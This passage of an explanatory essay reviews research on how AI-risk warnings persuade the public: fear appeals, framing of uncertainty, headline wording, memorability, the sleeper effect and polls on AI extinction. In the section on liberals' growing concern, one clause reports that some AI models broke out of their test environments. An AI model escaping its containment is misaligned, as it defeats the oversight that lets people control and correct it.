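| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |

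So efficacy statements matter, as Witte's model predicts. But messages without one still had a small positive effect on average, which counts against the popular claim that frightening people without reassuring them backfires.

The table compares different studies, which also differed in topic and audience. Chu's experiment, published in 1966 and included in the meta-analysis, gives a cleaner comparison because it varied efficacy within a single study and measured behaviour. With roughly 240 people at each level of efficacy, the effect of fear on behaviour was 0.36 when efficacy was low, 0.52 when it was medium and 1.71 when it was high.

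Very frightening messages were about as persuasive as moderately frightening ones, with a difference of −0.05. On this evidence, an insider who replaces "a serious risk" with "could kill us all" doesn't make the warning more or less persuasive. But only 21 samples included both levels of fear, and the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a fairly large difference in either direction is still possible.

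Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that messages stressing severity alone changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages stressing personal risk alone did change behaviour, though only just. Warnings of extinction are severe by definition, but a writer can easily leave out the reader's own risk, because "humanity" is an abstract victim. In a 1965 experiment by Powell, also in the meta-analysis, a threat to the listener's family changed attitudes in the intended direction (0.84), a threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01) and a threat to the listener himself backfired (−0.52). Powell had at most 28 men in each comparison, so this is only a hint, but it fits the message test in which messages about jobs and children mobilised people better than those about existential risk.

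The comparison with AI warnings is weakest when it comes to what people can do about the threat. Of the 248 samples, 202 were about health, where the person at risk can usually act, for example by quitting smoking. Even the messages without an efficacy statement recommended an action, though they didn't say it was easy or effective. Hubinger's reply recommended nothing, so it isn't really a fear appeal in this sense, and the average of 0.21 may overstate its effect.

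An insider could ask readers to phone their legislators. Fear is best at promoting one-off actions like this, and almost anyone can make a phone call. It's much harder to believe that one call will slow an international race. A vaccine protects the person who gets it even if nobody else does, but a law on AI needs many callers and probably some foreign governments too.

Researchers also still disagree about the health evidence. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok and colleagues argue that fear works only in very rare cases. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok found negative effects. Only 71 of their own 248 samples measured whether people felt afraid, so most can't show that fear persuaded them.

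Evidence about behaviour is particularly scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally got people to look for information, talk to others, and hold more favourable attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour. It found that people who saw a flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated if it included a fear appeal.

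### A gloomy message about the climate

Climate change is a better comparison than smoking, because nobody can escape it by changing their own habits. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The comparison group read a passage of literature.

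Afterwards, participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. They could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each page they completed, up to eight, earned one tree.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1 percent, more than any other intervention the researchers tested, but it also appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted. None of the 11 interventions increased planting in the main analysis. Asking people to write a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points out of 100.

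Gloom also affected people differently depending on their prior beliefs. It made even people who generally don't believe in climate change more willing to share, but it seemed to reduce support for climate policy among those who began with low to moderate belief, which a count of shares alone would not show.

The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five interventions increased planting, but the gloomy message wasn't among them. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that people who had just read about an enormous problem may have thought planting a few trees was futile. This explanation would fit Witte's model, but they didn't test it.

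The experiment supports the general idea that frightening messages can increase sharing without increasing effort. But it didn't test whether a frightening post spreads, so it may not explain Coxon's 164,000 reposts. Participants were asked about sharing a practical tip rather than the gloomy message. The tip was that cutting meat and dairy from two out of three meals a day could reduce food-related emissions by 60 percent. Participants also only said whether they would share it, which is easier than doing so.

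The backfire could be a bigger problem for AI. Average belief in climate change was 85.7 out of 100, so gloom put off only a minority. Only about a quarter of American voters think AI is likely to end humanity. If doubters react to AI warnings as they did to the climate message, an alarming thread could reduce support for regulation among many of its readers. But they may react differently, because many of them already dislike AI companies for other reasons.

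In a later climate tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, telling people their own carbon footprints also failed to change their behaviour, though environmental agencies widely promote this method. In a forecasting experiment linked to the 63-country study, academics beat the general public at predicting effects on belief and policy support, but neither group could predict effects on behaviour. Insiders and campaigners who are sure that a shocking line will rouse or paralyse the public are probably overconfident.

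### Tests with warnings about AI

Critics of the 2023 statement complained that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, all in 2024. One group saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about catastrophic risks. Another group saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a comparison group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not differ between groups.

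The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Those are noticeable shifts for five headlines, but people in every group still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

The results on distraction are more mixed than the article's title suggests. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction became slightly more inclined to think AI could cause present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent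 evidence of distraction.

An insider can therefore mention extinction with little risk of making readers indifferent to bias or job losses. But the critics' complaint was partly about governments and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Legislatures have limited time for bills, so one issue can displace another more easily there than in a reader's mind.

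The headlines in the experiments also had no named speaker, so the results can't show whether an insider would have moved people more. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for a petition and for AI policies as well, but their article doesn't report the effects on either.

A more recent test used much longer texts. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly asked whether describing AI in human terms, for example by writing that models "think", affects readers' opinions. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about AI, with or without such language, and it made little or no difference.

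To check that reading could change opinions at all, Hou and colleagues gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks. One said that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The 97 people whose answers counted viewed AI's effect on society more negatively after reading the packet. The researchers report a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. This measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

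The readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor of about 37), which could be awkward for insiders who want governments to require outside tests. In Witte's terms, the packet may have raised perceived threat and lowered perceived efficacy, leaving readers more worried about AI and less confident in a leading remedy. However, some of the drop may come from the questions themselves, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and gave them to everyone in the same order.

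The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to what insiders fear. So reading a set of doom-laden articles can make people more negative about AI without clearly persuading them of the particular danger the articles describe.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a larger shift among people at the Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. This makes sense, because the newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose only from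 93 to 96 percent, since almost everyone had agreed already.

These attendees heard a talk, a two-sided conversation and answers to questions, whereas someone scrolling past a post on X sees it for a few seconds. The event also had no comparison group, so some people may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the event was meant to achieve.

| Test | What people read or heard | What moved | What didn't clearly move |
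|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines about catastrophic risk | Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe | Concern about present harms |
| Hou and colleagues | Several pages of "Doomsday" articles | View of AI's effect on society; faith in safety testing | Belief that humans may lose control |
| Harvard event | A talk and discussion about extinction | Estimated risk, mostly among newcomers | Priority, which was already near its maximum |

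None of the three describes a follow-up weeks later, so they don't show how long the changes lasted. They also leave a gap on policy, where the best hint is still how the Engagious focus groups responded to the Hugging Face breach, which didn't come from a controlled experiment.

### Speaking against one's own interest

Most of these tests did not have an insider give the warning, even though the source is what makes these warnings unusual. In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied how a speaker's apparent motives affect persuasion. Students read a speech by a political candidate who attacked a company for polluting a river. They found it more convincing when the candidate had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters. When a candidate known for environmental views gave the same speech to environmentalists, readers could attribute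 it to his bias or his wish to please the crowd.

This helps explain why people listen to an AI researcher who attacks AI companies. Readers expect people to defend the industry that pays them, so when someone criticizes it instead, the facts seem the likeliest reason. But readers who think labs exaggerate the danger to impress investors won't be surprised by a chief executive's warning, and will hear it as ordinary salesmanship. That explanation is less plausible for Coxon, who lost equity. The candidate in the experiment made no such sacrifice, so the study supports the idea that surprise can build trust but doesn't show how much a sacrifice adds.

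It also suggests that warnings from some insiders are less surprising than others. Hubinger works on alignment, and readers may expect an alignment researcher to worry about it, just as they expect an environmentalist to oppose pollution. By this logic, a warning from Jensen Huang, who sells AI chips and mocks predictions of catastrophe, would be as persuasive as many warnings from safety teams.

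A credible speaker may partly make up for a warning that offers no remedy. A 1975 experiment by Fukada, also included in the fear meta-analysis, tried to persuade women to get tested for syphilis and varied both the source's credibility and the message's efficacy. The figures show how much the frightening version added in each case.

| | Less credible source | More credible source |
|---|---|---|
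| Low efficacy | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| High efficacy | 0.31 | 0.89 |

Fear failed only when the source lacked credibility and the message also lacked efficacy. That is encouraging for an insider with no remedy to offer, but each figure comes from just 76 women, and other studies in the meta-analysis don't all agree. Fear had a somewhat larger effect when the source was credible in a study by Umeh (0.25 against 0.06), but a slightly smaller one in a study by de Hoog and colleagues (0.25 against 0.41). All the women in Fukada's experiment could also get a test, whatever the message told them about it, while people warned about superintelligence have no equivalent step to take.

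### A range or a vague phrase

Advocates of blunt warnings worry that caveats make a speaker sound unsure. In four online experiments with 4,249 people, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues found that whether they do depends on the kind of caveat (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first, people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone given the unemployment text read that an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work. Some also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that there was some uncertainty and that "it could be somewhat higher or lower". The verbal caveat made people trust the number less, but the range made no significant difference.

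Across all four experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal statement by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with a range (0.03) but fell by 0.21 with a verbal statement. The pattern was the same for immigration, a much more contested subject, and people's own views on immigration didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty. A range also didn't reduce trust among 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people.

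In one experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding the range "between 17,000 and 215,000" didn't significantly reduce their trust in the number, but writing the same uncertainty as plus or minus 99,000 did. Readers who saw the word "estimated" or "around" didn't perceive the figure as any less certain than readers who saw the number alone, so the "about" in "about 10 percent" may do little to convey uncertainty.

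This suggests that an insider would lose less trust by saying "I'd put it somewhere between 5 and 20 percent" than by saying "it could be higher or lower, nobody really knows". It also suggests that a warning may not have to leave out its uncertainty to be believed. The experiments didn't measure whether people found the hedged versions duller or were less likely to pass them on.

But statisticians measure unemployment, and the researchers were studying uncertainty about the present. They distinguish it from uncertainty about the future, which people generally dislike when making decisions. An insider's 10 percent is a forecast of something that has never happened. It already expresses uncertainty, so giving a range adds a second layer, and the experiments didn't test how people respond to that. Hinton's firmest range, from 1 to 99 percent, is honest but might strike many people as admitting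 he has no idea.

Averages can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research on environmental health risks in which 25 to 49 percent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An insider who gives a range will probably gain more trust than they lose, but some readers will doubt the expertise of someone who can't give a single number.

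## Experiments on length, headlines and memory

An insider who gives a range such as 5 to 20 percent may lose little trust, but many readers will never reach it. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a study of clickbait training, cites earlier research in which only 40 percent of news readers went beyond the headline. Researchers have excellent evidence on which headlines people click but weaker evidence on which words they remember, and none of it comes from warnings about AI.

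### Negative words and clicks

The website Upworthy became famous for clickbait in the early 2010s. Its editors often had to write 25 headlines for a story, then showed the most promising ones to visitors at random and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these trials from 2013 to 2015. Visitors saw the 53,699 headlines 205 million times and clicked about 2.8 million times. All the headlines in a trial led to the same story, so the story can't be the reason some got more clicks than others.

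In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word (such as "wrong", "bad" or "awful") raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, while each positive word lowered it by 1 percent. The absolute effect is small, because the average headline got a click from 1.39 percent of displays, and one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42 percent.

Robertson and colleagues expected words associated with fear and anger to attract clicks, but fear words slightly reduced them and anger words had no clear effect. The fear result doesn't fit Nathan Lambert's claim in Interconnects that "fear sells". Moral words also reduced clicks, and they made negative words less effective at attracting them. If the Upworthy results applied to X, the moral accusation in Coxon's opening post ("Neither company is acting responsibly") should have put people off.

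Clicks on Upworthy may not be a good guide to reposts on X. Sharing is public, unlike clicking, so people may care how a post makes them look. Robertson and colleagues note that earlier research linked fear and anger to sharing, and *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the finding stated in its title. Lambert could therefore be right about reposts on X even though fear didn't increase clicks on Upworthy.

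### Simple words and short headlines

On Upworthy, a headline one standard deviation longer than average had about 4 percent higher odds of a click. In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) found that the number of characters made no clear difference at the Washington Post. They focused more on simplicity, which they scored by combining length with how common the words were, how easy the text was to read and how informal it sounded.

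In 7,371 Washington Post trials from 2021 and 2022, simpler headlines tended to get more clicks. The correlation between differences in simplicity and differences in clicks was only 0.055, so simplicity accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation. On Upworthy the correlation was 0.022. An effect this small can still bring many clicks to a newspaper with tens of millions of readers, but it would make little difference to a single resignation post.

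Simplicity made a much bigger difference in a survey experiment with 524 people. Participants looked at ten headlines and picked the one they would read. Some saw simple versions of the test headlines, and others saw complex ones. In the simple group, 69 percent picked a test headline, compared with 44 percent in the complex group. A few minutes later, Shulman and colleagues tested whether people recognised phrases from the headlines. The simple group did better by 0.55 standard deviations, probably because they had paid more attention.

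Professional journalists who took the same test neither preferred the simple headlines nor read them more carefully. AI researchers also read difficult text for a living, so they may be just as bad as journalists at guessing what other people will skip. The 2023 statement opens with the four-syllable word "Mitigating", whereas each word in "Kill us all" has one syllable.

A warning can be both plain and hedged, since "I think" and "maybe one in ten" are as simple as "kill us all". *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) also gives some reason to think that readers will tolerate caveats, at least in science news.

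The headline trials compared headlines with slightly longer ones, so they don't show whether Pachocki should have written 300 words instead of 3,000.

### Could wording explain Coxon's reach?

Coxon's thread had over 150 million views when Forlini wrote about it, against the 6.1 million that Lichtenberg gives for Leike's. That is about 25 times as many. Suppose the whole difference came from negative words, and each one multiplied the audience by 1.023, as it multiplied clicks on Upworthy. The number of extra negative words, n, would then have to satisfy:

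1.023ⁿ = 150 ÷ 6.1 ≈ 24.6

n = ln 24.6 ÷ ln 1.023 ≈ 141

Coxon would have needed about 141 more negative words than Leike to explain the gap in their views. Coxon's opening post has 39 words, and only one or two, such as "gambling", are obviously negative. Two extra negative words would have raised Leike's 6.1 million views to about 6.4 million. With the later count of 169 million views for Coxon, the number of words needed rises only to 146.

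Even this overstates the effect of wording, because Robertson and colleagues measured the share of words that were negative, not the number. A longer text can't keep gaining clicks by adding more negative words. By their estimate, a 15-word headline of only negative words would get about 41 percent more clicks than one with none, though nobody has tested such a headline. With 41 percent more views, Leike would have had 8.6 million.

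Rewriting a whole headline can have a larger effect than changing only how negative it is. In one of the trials that Robertson and colleagues print as examples, the best headline got clicks from 0.92 percent of displays and the worst from 0.21 percent. That ratio of more than four to one is large for two headlines on the same story, but far below 25 to one.

A more serious problem is that clicks aren't views. On X, reposts lead to more views, so a small difference in how often people repost something can become a larger difference in how many people see it.

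If every 100 displays of a post lead, through reposts, to another 97, those 97 lead to about 94 more, and so on, until the post has had about 33 displays for each original one. If changing one word made people repost it 2.3 percent more often, every 100 displays would lead to 99.2 more, and the total would nearly quadruple, to about 130 displays for each original one.

But this only works for a post that was already close to spreading without limit. If every 100 displays lead to only 50 more, the same change raises the total per initial display from 2 to about 2.05. So Coxon's wording may have made a large difference, but only if something else, such as public alarm or his colleagues' endorsements, had already made people very willing to repost him. In May 2024, the same words might have spread little further than Leike's.

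### Why people repeat some lines

Film lines are useful for studying what people remember because people quote them so often. But a famous line often comes at a dramatic moment, which can draw attention to it just as a resignation makes an insider's words more interesting. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *You had me at hello*, used the scripts of about 1,000 films to separate the words from the moment. They matched each line that users of the film database IMDb had listed as memorable with an unlisted line of the same length, spoken by the same character as near as possible in the script. This gave them about 2,200 pairs.

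In about 60 percent of the pairs, the memorable line had the more unusual words, compared with ordinary news text. Its grammar was about as ordinary as the other line's, and by one measure more so. Memorable lines were also more general. They used "a" more often, the past tense less, and fewer third-person pronouns, such as "he", "it" and "they", which usually refer to something already mentioned. Someone who had missed the rest of the film could still understand these lines and use them in a new situation.

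Here is how four lines from the warnings compare, judged by eye.

| Line | Unusual words, ordinary grammar? | Makes sense on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Leike: safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Yes, "shiny" is an odd word for software | Yes, and it would suit almost any company |
| Sharma: "the world is in peril" | Only "peril" is unusual | Yes, but nothing connects it to AI |
| Coxon: "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Ordinary grammar, but common words | No, because of "it" |
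| Yudkowsky and Soares: "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" | Ordinary grammar, but common words | No, "it" could be anything |

Leike's line fits the findings best, which may help explain why three outlets chose it and why Lichtenberg was still quoting it two years later.

Coxon's line shows how making a phrase easy to repeat can damage its meaning. The headline version, "AI could kill us all", makes sense on its own, as memorable film lines tend to, but headline writers cut the fact that he was reporting his colleagues' belief. He could have made this cut less tempting by writing something like "AI's own builders think it could kill us all", which is nine words long and also makes sense on its own, though an editor might still have shortened it.

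The book title is a counterexample, because people repeat it despite its common words and unexplained "it." Perhaps the mystery helps. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found only average tendencies, and a computer program using all their measures picked the memorable line 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. About 11,300 people who tried an online version of the task averaged 72 percent. So phrasing matters, but a writer can't count on these rules to produce a famous line.

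The film study also can't show that shorter warnings are more memorable, because both lines in each pair were the same length. The researchers assumed that short lines are easier to remember. They counted a line as "memorable" if a fan had listed it, which doesn't mean that most viewers could recall it.

The film study's finding that memorable lines use unusual words seems to contradict Shulman and colleagues, who found that common words get more clicks. But the film study also found unusual combinations of words in memorable lines, so a writer can partly satisfy both findings by combining everyday words in an unexpected way, as "shiny products" does. Some of the conflict probably remains, because the wording that gets people to read something may not be the wording they later quote.

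### Headlines that mislead people who read on

In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) tested whether reading the article is enough to correct the impression left by a misleading headline. According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 students read invented news stories, including one in which burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much more over the long term. Half saw a headline about the downward trend and half saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up", both of which were true.

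On a quiz straight after reading the same text, students who had seen the headline about the main point scored 58 percent, while those who had seen the misleading headline scored 46 percent. The misleading headline impaired their memory more than their reasoning. StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014) quotes a New Yorker article explaining that the misdirection was obvious enough for readers to notice and correct for it when drawing conclusions.

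With opinion pieces, Pacific Standard reports that headlines didn't affect what people remembered, but according to the clickbait study, they can affect how readers judge the subject. Ecker and colleagues think that a headline pushes readers towards one interpretation, and that readers then struggle to update their memory when the article doesn't fit it.

Insurance Business's "human extinction" headline on the 2024 whistleblowers' letter resembles the one in the burglary experiment. If the result carries over, even people who read the whole story would have remembered the four demands less well than under a headline about whistleblowing. Pachocki's essay is more like an opinion piece. Its readers might remember his argument well and still think he wanted labs to slow down immediately, because the headline they saw left out "for much longer".

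These are small experiments with students, and a single quiz can't show how long the effect of a misleading headline lasts. But they suggest that an insider who worries about such headlines shouldn't rely on the article to correct them.

### The gist and the exact words

In their fuzzy-trace theory, the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd propose that people who read something form both a verbatim memory of the exact words and numbers and a gist memory of what they took them to mean. Under the theory, people form both at once, but verbatim memory fades faster and people mostly use the gist to make decisions.

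The verbatim details of Hubinger's post include "more than 10 percent", "within the next decade" and "I personally think". A month later, a reader might have forgotten all of these and remember only that someone at Anthropic thinks AI could kill everyone. That summary would be reasonably accurate, but it would fit an estimate of 2 percent or 60 percent equally well. If readers do forget in this way, insiders who spend a long time choosing between 10 and 15 percent are choosing a detail that few readers will remember.

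Readers may also draw different gists from the same number. One may take 10 percent to mean "probably fine" and another "far too dangerous". Hinton makes clear that he means the second with his bus comparison, "you wouldn't get on the bus". A reader who forgets the figure can still remember not to get on. Even someone who disagrees with Hinton can tell from the comparison what they disagree about.

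Readers can also form the wrong gist before they forget anything. Many of the people who disagreed with the 2023 statement took "alongside" to mean "as bad as" while they were answering questions about the sentence, so better memory wouldn't have helped them. Gist memory would also explain why Hinton's odds have been variously reported as the odds of a takeover, extinction or societal collapse, but carelessness would explain it equally well, since journalists can look up his exact words.

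### Forgetting a reason to doubt

During the Second World War, researchers showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and found that it had changed opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. This was surprising, since the effects of a persuasive message normally fade. One explanation is that soldiers first discounted the film as propaganda, then remembered its content but no longer connected it with its source. Psychologists call this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect.

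Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports. In each, people received a persuasive message along with a reason to doubt it, such as an untrustworthy source or a note that the message was false. Researchers measured their agreement soon afterwards and again an average of about two and a half weeks later.

| What people received | Change in agreement over time (standard deviations) |
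|---|---|
| A message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| A message with a reason to doubt it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |
| A message that they were able and motivated to think about, then a reason to doubt it | About +0.25 |

Overall, people given a reason to doubt the message became no more persuaded than people given none. Agreement clearly rose only when the reason to doubt came after the message and people had thought about what they read. It didn't rise when the reason came first.

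Critics often dismiss AI warnings as marketing. A reader might go through Samuel Marks's five numbered points carefully and then see a commentator call them hype. That reader may be unconvinced that day but find the points more persuasive a few weeks later, after forgetting the commentator. This delayed persuasion shouldn't occur in someone who had already decided that AI companies exaggerate, because the doubt would come before the points. It probably wouldn't occur in people who scrolled past the posts with little thought, either.

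The type of doubt may matter too. Agreement rose by 0.22 after notes saying a message was false, but by only 0.02 when the source was untrustworthy. However, the notes always came after the message, and this timing could account for much of the gap. When people learned afterwards that the source was untrustworthy, the rise was 0.09, with a margin of error that included zero.

A published correction works much like one of those notes. Some readers may have forgotten the AI Futures Project's clarification of its forecasts but remembered the year 2027.

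The drop of 0.21 suggests that a trusted speaker's advantage wears off, which is less welcome news for insiders. Coxon's job and the equity he gave up were good reasons to take him seriously in September 2026. By the end of the year, some people may have remembered the claim that AI could kill us all but forgotten that a researcher from Anthropic had made it. A line such as "AI's own builders think it could kill us all" might stay persuasive for longer, because the source is part of the claim.

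These experiments are far from a perfect match for the insiders' warnings. Most of the participants were university students, a typical group had only 27 people, and the messages averaged about 510 words of argument on subjects such as a four-day working week. Coxon's opening post contains hardly any argument, so readers have less to remember once their doubts have gone. Pachocki's essay and Marks's thread are closer to what the researchers tested.

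Testing the real warnings would not be difficult. Researchers could show one group Hubinger's post as he wrote it and another group the same post without the number, then ask both a month later what he had said, how likely he thought a catastrophe was and where he worked.

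## Polls and political reaction

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on the September warnings, so the best evidence on whether they changed many minds comes from opinion polls. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and extinction since 2023, and the results depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### "Concerned", "likely" and "could"

In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, by "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned. An earlier question had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people more worried, so YouGov ran a second poll without it. This time people could first say that AI ending humanity was impossible, and 10 percent did, but 46 percent were again very or somewhat concerned.

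The second poll also asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and 44 percent thought it at least somewhat likely. That matched the share who were concerned about it, but the two measures can differ. In the same poll, 62 percent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe people out, but only 42 percent were concerned about it.

More people were concerned about AI ending humanity (46 percent) than about humanity ending from any cause (43 percent), which is inconsistent, since the second includes the first. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more plausible than the general one that contains it. So a pollster who names AI will probably find more worry about it than people would have volunteered.

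Polls find the most agreement when they ask what AI "could" do. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports an August 2023 YouGov survey in which 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. When YouGov (2023) repeated its question about concern in November, 43 percent said they were concerned. The gap may come from the wording rather than a change in opinion, because someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can agree that AI "could someday" be a threat without being concerned about it.

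In a Yahoo/YouGov survey of late 2025, 53 percent called it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central, even though "will" ought to be harder to accept than "could". In the same survey, 60 percent thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, so at least 13 percent called both likely. They may have thought AI would do one and then the other, but some people probably call almost anything they have heard about "somewhat likely".

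Jain's poll of voters in May and June 2026 found that only 27 percent thought extinction from AI likely. The apparent fall by half in a few months is more likely to come from differences in the questions, answer options and people surveyed than from a real change in opinion, because other attitudes toward AI were getting worse. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026.

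Two polls published after Coxon's thread again used the word "could". In a Politico poll described by Landymore, about two-thirds of Americans rated the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity as "moderate" or higher. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses two hedges, reporting that 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

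| When | What the pollster asked about | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | The possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| April 2023 | AI ending humanity | At least somewhat likely | 44% |
| August 2023 | Whether AI could someday threaten humanity's existence | Yes | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Late 2025 | "AI will destroy humanity" | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
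| May–June 2026 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| September 2026 | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | At least moderate | About two-thirds |
| September 2026 | Future AI that "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

Comparing the 27 percent with either September figure would wrongly suggest that belief in extinction had more than doubled over the summer. Landymore's headline has a smaller problem, since it calls most Americans "terrified" based on a question about risk, not feelings. When YouGov (2026) offered people a list of feelings about AI that spring, 23 percent chose "scared" and 54 percent chose "cautious".

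### Extinction as a low priority

Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, so only about 2 percent can have both thought it likely and listed AI. Most of those who listed AI must have had other reasons.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives. YouGov's spring survey fits this view: 61 percent expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19 percent expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI a priority. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls barely showed how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

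Voters' main fear also differs slightly from that of many insiders. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. Hinton said he began speaking up about loss of control because people worried more about misuse, and three years of warnings have evidently not reversed that order.

### Before and after September

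A good way to test the claim that Coxon and his colleagues made would be to ask similar samples the same question about extinction in late August and again in mid-September. No American pollster appears to have published such a pair of polls. The closest substitutes have large gaps between surveys or ask about something else.

YouGov's question about the end of the human race has the longest record. MarketingProfs reports that concern fell from 46 percent in April 2023, just before Hinton left Google, to 36 percent by late 2024. Hinton's interviews, the one-sentence statement, Leike's thread and the whistleblowers' letter all appeared between those dates. Concern might have fallen further without them, but they didn't start a lasting rise. According to YouGov (2025), concern was 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so some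 of the increase may be noise.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the latest figures. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. AI models improved enormously over those three years, and some broke out of their test environments, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of one week of posts on X. But it does count against the idea that blunt warnings frighten everybody, since conservatives could read the same headlines and, on average, ended up no more worried than before.

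In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The "could someday" poll of 2023 had found almost no party gap. One possible reason for the gap is that President Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Another is who gives the warnings, since the names of AI executives failed to convince conservatives in the Engagious focus groups.

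Quinnipiac's polls provide the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for September. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In the poll published on 30 September, after the most widely seen AI warning ever posted, the figure was 53 percent. But the question is about daily life, and a person can expect AI to be useful at work and still think it may kill everyone.

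In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent thought AI was developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64 percent said so in an AP-NORC poll published in October. Together, the two figures would suggest that the warnings calmed people down, but comparing different pollsters would be worse than having no comparison.

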